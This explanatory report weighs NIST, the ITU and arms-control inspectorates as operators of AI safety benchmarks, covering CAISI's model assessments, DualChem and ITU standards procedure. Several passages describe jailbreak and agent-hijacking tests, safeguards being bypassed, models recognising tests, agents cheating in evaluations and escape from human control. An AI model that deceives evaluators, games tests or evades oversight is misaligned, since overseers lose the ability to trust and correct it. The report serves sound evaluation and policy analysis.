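# Which existing bodies could run AI safety benchmarks: NIST, the ITU and the nuclear and chemical inspectorates as models

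## What it takes to run an AI safety benchmark

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks measure capabilities such as mathematics or programming. A safety benchmark measures dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to build a weapon.

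Governments are interested in AI safety benchmarks because private companies build most of the frontier models (the most capable models at any given time) and run many of the tests on their own products. A government that wants an outside check needs a body to run it. The candidates include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunication standards; national testing institutes that share their methods; and a new international agency modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. They are hard to compare because running a benchmark involves several kinds of work, and an organisation that is good at one may be unsuited to another.

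### Tests, standards and inspections

An evaluation is any structured test of a model, including benchmarks, sessions in which experts probe a model by hand, and trials that measure whether people do a task better with the model than without it. Not everyone uses the words this way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), calls each single set of tasks an "evaluation" and says in a footnote that others would call it a benchmark. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still inviting comments in August 2026 on what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" mean for AI. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the vocabularies of the various standards bodies overlap only in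 part, which makes test results hard to compare across borders.

Older industries have settled words for most of this. A standard is a document that sets down agreed requirements or methods, usually for voluntary use. Conformity assessment, in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations share, is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Testing means determining some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. Inspection means examining a thing and deciding whether it meets requirements, with room for professional judgement where the requirements are general. A blood test is testing, and the regular check of a fire extinguisher is inspection. (In arms control, "inspection" has a more physical sense: officials from an international body visit a site to check what a state has declared.)

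A benchmark score by itself is only a test result. If a model scores 60% on a set of dangerous tasks, nobody can call that a pass or a fail until somebody has stated what score is too high.

The same vocabulary classifies assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party assessment, as does an outside consultant who works under the developer's control. A second party has an interest as a user. ISO/IEC gives government purchasing offices and regulators that protect consumers as examples. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. By that definition, a state laboratory is not a third party when it tests a model that its government's ministries plan to buy.

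Writing a test method is different work from running the test. A committee can write a method in public, once, and revise it every few years. Whoever runs the test has to obtain the model, pay for computing time, handle material that may be secret and vouch for the result, and repeat all of this for each new model. Standards organisations often only write the methods. ISO's *Conformity assessment* tells companies that want a certificate to find an external certification body, because ISO doesn't certify companies itself. Even a good written method leaves a lot of work to be done. The International Network's guide is meant for evaluators using existing tests, and doesn't cover how to build new ones or interpret the results.

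### Six jobs, followed through one benchmark

The work divides into six jobs:

1. choosing the risk to measure;
2. writing the method;
3. building and guarding the test items;
4. gaining access to the model;
5. running the test and reporting;
6. checking the result and acting on it.

A hypothetical benchmark on dangerous chemistry might have 300 items. Each item describes a practical obstacle that an untrained person would meet while trying to make a toxic agent, and a grader scores whether the model's answer would get that person past it.

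The operator's first job is to choose the risk and define exactly what the score measures. For chemistry, the score could measure a model's knowledge, its willingness to answer dangerous questions, or the practical help it gives a person at a bench. The best-known real test of knowledge is WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 408 multiple-choice questions on matters such as synthesis, procurement and purification. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a human expert score of 43.3% on it, and every frontier model in that comparison did significantly better. The same report measured how often models refused openly dangerous chemical questions and found refusal rates of 1.3% for Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and 92.7% for Llama-3.1-8b. Neither test measures practical help, which is what the invented benchmark aims to measure.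 The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own tests, says that a higher WMDP-Chem score does not on its own demonstrate an operational weapons capability. To choose the risk well, the operator needs people who know how chemical weapons programmes succeed and fail. It also needs some standing with governments, since the choice of which dangers count is partly political.

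The benchmark next needs a protocol that sets how to put each item to the model, how many attempts to allow and what the grader looks for. Small choices change the result a great deal. Suppose the model gives usable help on one attempt in ten for every item. Its score, averaged over attempts, is 10%. If an item instead counts as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both numbers are correct, but 10% describes a casual user and 65% describes a patient one who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

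The method must also specify how much effort evaluators put into drawing out the model's abilities, which they call capability elicitation. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look harmless. But if evaluators adjust their prompts on the same items they use for the final score, the score comes out too high. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the items into separate sets, with a handful for exploring, roughly 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. Writing such a method takes expertise in measurement and the trust of the people who will have to accept the results, but hardly any secrecy or computing power. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, covers the same topics: setting objectives, running the test,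 and analysing and reporting the results.

Writing the test questions is slower and more expensive, because it has to be done by chemists. Over twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners built WMDP, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Amazon describes a separate chemistry test in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Experts sorted 105 chemicals into dangerous, safe and contested, and wrote prompts for each. They also provided correct answers for the safe questions and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones.

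The test items need guarding for two reasons. If they leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and scores rise without any change in the underlying ability. This risk applies to any benchmark, and it is why NIST's newest testing programme uses data that the models have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. The second reason is specific to safety benchmarks, whose items can be dangerous. A set of 300 obstacles to making a toxic agent, with model answers attached, is something close to a manual, so the operator needs secure storage and vetted staff.

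The operator also needs access to the model. If the developer has published the model's files (an "open-weight" model), the operator can download them without permission. NIST's AI testing centre, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since 2026, assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. The operator can buy access to a closed model like any customer, but can then test it only after release and with its safeguards on. Testing before release, or with the safeguards off, requires either the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to give access. CAISSI relies on consent. Its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, on subjects including chemical weapons.

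Access to a model can also put the operator's or the developer's secrets at risk. When the operator sends its 300 items to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, it needs the model's files, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and the skill to set them up properly. The International Network warns that a faulty set-up can degrade a model in ways that are hard to spot from the overall score, and that the risk is greatest when evaluators host the model themselves.

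The fifth job, running the test, takes computing power, but only a modest amount for a benchmark of this size. If the final measurement uses 75 of the 300 items and allows ten attempts at each, the model has to produce 750 answers, plus those needed for tuning. Paying people to check the work probably costs more. A second AI model usually grades open-ended answers, and chemists have to compare a sample of its grades with their own. Engineers have to read transcripts for signs that the model looked up answers online or found a solution file left in the test environment. They should also look for evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. The International Network asks evaluators to report when a model says it suspects a test, and adds that a model may be aware of one without saying so.

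The report needs a margin of error. With 75 items and a score of 60%, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 75, or about 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 49% to 71%. Using all 300 items for the final score would halve the margin but leave none for tuning. The report should also give the exact model version and settings so that others can repeat the run. It cannot include the items, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

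That is why the sixth job is to check the result and decide what to do about it. A second laboratory can repeat the test or examine the first one's records, but it must be independent enough for its agreement to count as evidence. Someone then has to decide whether the result calls for no action, extra safeguards, a delayed release or a ban. A benchmark score is rarely enough for that decision. Amazon combined its benchmarks with "uplift" studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Beam's developer weighed four kinds of evidence on biological weapons and concluded that its model added an immaterial amount to what open-weight models already offered. In both cases the company judged its own product. An outside body would need legal authority to overrule it, which the skills in the first five jobs don't confer.

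### Five bodies that already do some of this

According to NIST (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and has no member states. IEEE's reference entry *NIST* describes it as non-regulatory, meaning that it does not regulate industries or make standards compulsory. NIST writes measurement methods and supplies the reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments. It also runs AI tests through CAISI.

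The ITU was founded in 1865 to set common rules for international telegraph networks. It now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. Its Radio Regulations, which coordinate the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, are a treaty, but the ITU classes its 6,000-odd technical standards, known as ITU-T Recommendations, as non-mandatory until a country adopts them in law. Most of this work is of the second kind, writing the method, and it includes specifications for measuring equipment and for tests of telephone signalling. The ITU has also begun to write standards for AI benchmarks.

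"ISO/IEC" stands for two organisations that publish many standards jointly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which dates its founding to 1947, is non-governmental and has 173 national standards bodies as members, by the count in the World Economic Forum's *International Organization for Standardization (ISO)*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, covers electrical and electronic technology for around 170 countries. Neither can compel anyone to use its standards. ISO writes methods and leaves the checking to others, whereas the IEC also runs four conformity assessment systems whose members certify products, as Digital Watch's *International Electrotechnical Commission* explains. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, has had the testing of AI systems in its programme since at least 2024, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

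The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. It has 178 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency*. The treaty did one of the six jobs, choosing the risk, and the IAEA does three: it gains access, carries out the inspections and checks the findings. It cannot punish anyone itself, but its 35-member Board of Governors can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

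The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states. Its founders modelled it on the IAEA, and it carries out inspections in much the same way. According to Wasil and colleagues, it can send inspectors to any member, either on routine visits or to investigate an alleged violation. It also oversees the destruction of the stockpiles that members declare.

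## The case for NIST: a national measurement laboratory

NIST is well suited to most of the practical work of testing AI models. Its staff have spent decades comparing other people's software on equal terms. CAISSI, its AI centre, has agreements that let it examine American frontier models before their public release. The specialists who know how weapons programmes succeed, and are cleared to discuss it, work elsewhere in the same government. A new agency would have to build all of this from nothing while the models kept improving.

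NIST has recently worked on the first five of the six jobs in running a benchmark, from choosing the risk to running the test. It can also check other people's results, but it isn't a regulator, so it can't act on bad ones.

### Tests on data that developers never see

In 1992 NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) to compare search software. Research groups had been testing their programs on their own small collections, so nobody could tell a better method from an easier set of documents. NIST gave every group the same large collection and the same search topics. For each topic, each group submitted a ranked list of the documents its program found. NIST pooled the documents near the top of all the lists, and human assessors judged which ones were relevant. NIST then used these judgments to score every program with the same formulas. Because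 the assessors made their judgments after the groups submitted their lists, no group could tune its program to the answers.

NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. Developers send in a finished program, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs that the developers never receive, from sources such as visa applications and police bookings. A program can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person, and a developer can reduce either error by allowing more of the other. So NIST fixes the same rate of false matches for every program, for example one in a million comparisons, and ranks the programs by how many true matches they miss. Repeating the test has also given NIST a record of progress. In searches of a large database of police photographs, the best program failed 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

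NIST applied the same arrangement to current AI models in July 2026, when it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, describes two kinds of participant. Some provide a dataset and a task, and get measurements of leading models without running anything themselves. Others volunteer a model and learn how it compares with its rivals on the same hidden data and metrics. NIST keeps the data in a closed test environment and publishes the results.

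The first three AITE tasks test vision language models, which take both pictures and text as input, on image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more tasks. None of the first three is a safety benchmark, and testing for dangerous capabilities is CAISI's responsibility, but AITE is good evidence that NIST can still run a fair blind test.

### CAISSI's mandate and its agreements with developers

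The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, before it published the model assessments described below. NIST says the centre's present mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial "super intelligence", the government's current term for advanced AI.

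The mandate covers much more than safety testing. The centre helps industry write voluntary standards. It evaluates American and "adversary" systems, tracks how widely foreign systems are spreading, and assesses the state of international competition. It looks for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) in adversaries' models. It also represents American interests abroad, including by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

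CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but it can call on agencies that do classified work. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the other members as the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce pools its members' expertise for evaluations and passes the findings back to national security agencies. Their expertise matters most for writing test items, because some of the necessary knowledge about weapons is secret, and a university or private laboratory would have to rely on published sources.

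OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the centre in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. According to NIST's March presentation, a memorandum of understanding gives the centre privileged access to models before and after release. Under the memorandum, the centre shares its results with the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve their tests. The developer also waives its terms of service, which normally forbid customers to attack a model's safeguards, so that the centre can try to "jailbreak" the model (find prompts that make it ignore its restrictions). The presentation predates the three newest agreements, whose terms may differ.

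Nothing on that list lets the centre delay a release, order a fix or set a score above which a model can't be released. A developer that disliked a finding could release the model anyway. It could also decline to sign an agreement, because the mandate provides only for voluntary ones. The practical argument for this arrangement is that companies may show more to a laboratory that can't punish them. The centre also had pre-release access to frontier models years before any legislature might have voted to require it. But the arrangement is weakest when a company has a problem it wants to hide.

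The centre also signs research agreements with organisations that build tests. The March list included METR and SecureBio, two non-profits that evaluate AI models, along with RAND, Scale AI and several universities. These agreements give the centre access to private benchmarks, so it doesn't have to write every test item itself.

CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the memorandum supports AI evaluation during federal procurement. In that work CAISI tests on the buyer's behalf, so it is a second party rather than a neutral evaluator.

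### What the published assessments found

The centre's published assessments of Chinese models are the best evidence of what it can do. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

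Hidden test data seems to explain part of the difference. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, against 81% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. Leaked items would produce a wider gap on the unpublished test, as happened here. But the widest gap, 32% against 71%, came on a public set of hacking puzzles, so leaked answers can't explain all of the difference. DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests on which its model did well. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't choose them by their results.

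To combine the nine scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability pulls ahead. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

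A single score is convenient for ranking models but less suited to assessing safety, because a model can be mediocre overall and very good at one dangerous task. In its next assessment, CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber capabilities.

That assessment covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and CAISI finished it on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek V4 Pro and with three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview from Anthropic. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

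| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building cyberattacks) | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (unpublished programming test) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
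| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench comes closest to measuring a real danger. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 possible steps the model reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. All five models score above 90% on the science questions, and only the harder tests separate them.

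CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found the two models similar on its own set of short cyber tasks, but on longer exercises it placed GLM-5.2 nearer to the still older Opus 4.5. The two institutes work together, so they aren't fully independent, but they used different tests.

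CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 show why a testing body needs more than one benchmark. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first unmodified and then with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times, which alone would have made it look quite safe. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require much the same skills but include no stated malicious intent. It refused none of them, although each could run to 300 turns.

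It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though CAISI's biology test doesn't check whether the answers are correct. CAISI points out that all of these results understate the risk, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email. None of 31 published hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used its own software, which keeps modifying an attack until it succeeds. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American ones. Published attacks are a weaker test than this, and NIST warned in its March presentation that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker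 who adapts.

GLM-5.2 soon lost the open-weight lead. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32% on ExploitBench when CAISI assessed it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic and also ran their own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of Anthropic's models. These results may well be right, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a reader who wonders about its choice of tests has good reason to want a public laboratory to repeat them.

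The assessments also show that NIST's older way of working doesn't suit closed models. A face recognition company can give NIST its program to run. Similarly, CAISI could run the Chinese models on its own cloud servers because their files were public, so neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek saw any test items. But it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Each time CAISI gives PortBench to a closed model, the hidden items leave its own machines. An agreement can forbid the company to keep them, but CAISI can't check for itself whether the company complies.

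However, the agreements give CAISI access that ordinary customers can't buy. For the capability tests in the table, it used versions of the three American models with their safety filters switched off. Otherwise, a low score on ExploitBench might have meant only that a filter had interfered.

CAISI publishes detailed reports on the weaknesses of Chinese open-weight models because it can test them without anyone's permission, but it sends its reports on unreleased American models confidentially to their developers. American models appear in the published tables only for comparison. Outsiders can therefore judge fairly well how CAISI tests released models, but they have much less information about its pre-deployment testing, which is the main reason for the agreements.

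### DualChem: a chemistry test built with a company

CAISSI found a partner to write the chemistry test items. Scale AI, which builds data and tests for AI developers and governments, signed a research agreement with the centre in February 2025. The first resulting benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. Scale's experts then assembled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

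Earlier benchmarks mostly used plainly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions that either an honest or a dangerous chemist might ask. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave protein synthesis as an example, since the same process can yield a good material or a bad one.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the chemistry questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error at 50% is about two percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between a typical model and the best. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. They usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

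It's less clear how well DualChem measures danger. Scale wanted to learn how much uplift, or practical help, a novice gets from a model, but the published figures measure knowledge and willingness, and no novice took part. A model that gets 67% of the questions right may help a novice a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the 33% it gets wrong includes a step the whole process depends on.

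The partnership divides the work in a promising way. The government chose the risk, Scale had the chemists and capacity to write the questions, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that policy decisions have to stay with the government. Scale also keeps the questions secret, but that makes the test depend on the discretion of a private company, and Meta, which develops AI models itself, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Fenkell offered to build similar tests in any domain the government cares about, which would serve the public but also bring Scale more business.

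### The written methods

Even governments that would never let an American laboratory test their companies' models could use NIST's methods. NIST released three nonbinding guides to AI evaluation in 2026, each as an initial public draft.

The NIST document closest to benchmarks is a January draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI took comments on it until 31 March. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and based it partly on CAISI's work with American developers. The draft follows the order of an evaluator's work, and the assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 show what each stage involves in practice.

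1. *Define the objective and select the benchmarks.* For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI wanted to compare general capability across five fields. It fixed the list of tests in advance and included two that were not public.

2. *Implement and run the evaluation.* CAISI gave every model the same budget on each test, for example a million "weighted tokens" on PortBench. (A token is a fragment of text. Those the model writes count in full, and those it reads count for less.) To catch mistakes in its own set-up, CAISI first reproduced the scores that each Chinese developer had reported on GPQA-Diamond. Details of wording matter too. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on the mathematics tests without a particular prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

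3. *Analyse and report.* CAISI gives a standard error with its scores. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8 ± 5.4, so the two are level as far as anyone can tell. CAISI also warns readers that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts and budgets.

The draft covers only automated benchmarks. NIST says these can't meet every objective, and recommends them above all to evaluators who are short of time, expertise or money. It expects to write further guides for other kinds of evaluation.

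NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework, came out in August 2026, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that an organisation works through four stages to design an assessment around its own objectives, ending with a set of events that each produce data on something it wants to measure. A hospital checking whether a chatbot is reliable might combine a set of medical questions, a session in which experts try to trip it up, and a trial with nurses.

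That flexibility is useful to the hospital, but it is a drawback for comparing frontier models, because two organisations that each design their own contest will not get comparable results. A safety benchmark needs the same tasks and the same scoring for every developer. AI 200-2 could help a testing body decide which kinds of evidence to collect, but the body would still need something like AI 800-2 for each benchmark.

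The newest guide addresses the question that DualChem leaves open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft of SP 2400-801 on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" again stands for super intelligence. Evaluators usually measure uplift by comparing a group of people who work with the model to a group who work without it.

Such experiments are expensive and slow. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task unaided and 20% complete it with the model. The experimenter needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A benchmark can test a new model in days, but an experimenter has to recruit, supervise and pay 400 volunteers, and the developer may release a better model before they finish. Experimenters also can't ask volunteers to make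 a nerve agent, so they have to use a harmless substitute and then argue that success with it predicts success with the real thing. Evaluators have so far made these decisions study by study, and an agreed method would make their results easier to compare. The draft is only days old, so nobody has had time to show that it provides one.

NIST doesn't control the further step of turning a guide like these into an international standard. Its March presentation describes a pilot project in which NIST prepares early texts, called "zero drafts", with interested parties and then submits them to standards organisations. One of the first two outlines was on testing and evaluation.

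### Risks outside the national security remit

A fair objection to NIST is that CAISI looks for the wrong dangers, or too few of them. Its mandate directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", all of which involve a person misusing a model. Many researchers worry as much about loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developers never intended and they can't stop it. Others care more about wider harms such as discrimination, fraud or damage to children.

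The published record supports the objection on loss of control. The GLM-5.2 assessment has chapters on overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards. None tests whether the model deceives its users, resists correction or behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Agent hijacking is the closest topic, but it concerns outsiders taking over a model, not a model escaping human control without outside interference. The word "demonstrable" may be part of the problem, because loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

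The gap is narrower than it looks, however. One of the main abilities a model would need to escape anyone's control is breaking into computer systems without human help, and ExploitBench measures that ability, whether a person or the model itself puts it to use. CAISSI's published tests don't measure a model's inclination to do such things on its own, but there is some early work in this direction. The centre has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations to get higher scores, and NIST lists a newer guide to handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models. The words "such as" in the mandate would probably allow a benchmark on deception or sabotage, though CAISSI would have to decide that it wanted one.

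NIST knows how to measure wider harms, though this experience lies outside CAISSI. In 2019 NIST researchers ran 189 face recognition programs on more than 18 million photographs. Many of the programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces more often than white ones, frequently by a factor of 10 to 100. This study of discrimination used the same hidden photographs and common scoring as every other NIST face recognition test. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISSI, still runs a programme on the positive and negative effects of AI in use, and another on detecting deepfakes for the courts.

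Whether NIST will run AI safety benchmarks is a political matter. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks. It also asked NIST to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and CAISI has since scored one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, on its agreement with the party's narratives. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has a section on whether the model is cheaper to run than a comparable American one. A government can legitimately want to know these things, but finding out takes up the time of people who could be testing for something more dangerous. A later administration could easily reverse these priorities.

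None of this counts heavily against NIST for an American government worried about cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it matters more to everyone else. CAISI's mandate also includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards for advanced AI. A foreign government could trust every number in the GLM-5.2 report and still not want CAISI to decide what the world's safety tests should measure.

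## The case for the ITU: standards agreed among governments

A government that doesn't want an American agency to choose the world's safety tests could turn to the ITU. Nearly every country is a member, including the United States, China and Russia, whereas the International Network that wrote the evaluators' guide has only ten members. A country with no AI laboratory of its own can send an engineer to an ITU drafting meeting, propose wording, and object to a text before it becomes a standard.

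These countries have practical reasons to want a say. Their hospitals, banks and ministries use models that foreign companies built and tested mostly in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Kyrgyz, and evaluators in Washington or London may not think to test for this.

The ITU's supporters also argue that governments can still agree on standards when they can't agree on much else. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that several speakers at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026 thought binding global rules were out of reach for now. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, told the summit that standards were the most practical way into international cooperation on AI.

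A voluntary standard can change what companies do because customers can ask them to meet it. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, said at the summit that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets. A health ministry in a small country, for instance, could ask every company bidding for a chatbot contract for results from the same ITU test, and wouldn't need the staff to design its own.

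But a large membership rarely agrees. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told the same audience that finding agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". The ITU avoids much of this difficulty by using an approval procedure that treats silence as agreement.

### How the ITU approves a standard

The ITU's main AI benchmark standard is Recommendation F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models: Benchmark*. Its backers call it the world's first international standard for benchmarking foundation models. These models, which include all frontier language models, are trained on such broad data that people can adapt them to many tasks.

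The formal process began on 19 June 2024, when the ITU registered F.748.44 as a work item, an entry in its public work programme that lists a planned text's title and editors. F.748.44 had four editors and now comes under Study Group 21, the ITU's expert committee on multimedia.

The study group gave its consent on 24 January 2025, seven months after registration. Consent means that the experts at a meeting consider the text ready for a final review by the whole membership, which comes before approval. The ITU's secretariat then posts the draft online for a four-week "Last Call", when member states and member companies can comment on equal terms. According to ITU's *Standards approval*, the draft is approved if nobody sends anything beyond editorial corrections. If somebody does, the experts usually revise the text and post it for another three weeks. If there are further comments, the text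 goes back to the next study group meeting.

ITU approved F.748.44 on 16 March 2025 without changing the Last Call text. The approval record in its *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) gives the status code "A", which ITU's *About AAP* defines as approval without changes. Texts approved with typographical corrections have a separate code.

The whole process took about nine months, with 51 days between consent and approval. That is close to the average of two months for approval since the ITU introduced this procedure in 2001. Until the mid-1990s, the ITU needed around four years to approve and publish a typical standard.

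When a text is approved without comments, every member may have been content with it, or few may have read it. The second explanation deserves some weight. Arnaud Taddei, a security strategist at the chip and software company Broadcom who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

A single member's objection can hold up a draft, so standards on uncontroversial subjects pass more easily. Governments would find far more to object to in a benchmark on biological weapons than in a test of reading comprehension. The ITU also sends standards with regulatory implications through its traditional approval process instead of this fast track. It would probably have to use the traditional process to set a score above which developers shouldn't release a model.

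### What the ITU's AI standards measure

Evaluators who follow F.748.44 test a model's understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The ITU's published table of contents lists a separate clause for each. An evaluator might test understanding by asking the model questions about a contract, and generation by asking it to draft one. Robustness usually means that a model still answers correctly when someone rewords or misspells the question.

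ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes test data that include multiple-choice and "subjective" questions at different levels of difficulty. Software can mark the multiple-choice answers, but an essay or summary often needs a human judge, and the standard covers both automated and manual evaluation.

F.748.44 sets requirements for a test but doesn't supply one. It has clauses on datasets, methods and tools, and an appendix of use cases, but no annex of questions. Two laboratories could follow it, write different questions, and give the same model quite different scores. Of the six jobs in running a benchmark, F.748.44 covers part of the second, writing the method, but somebody else has to build the test items.

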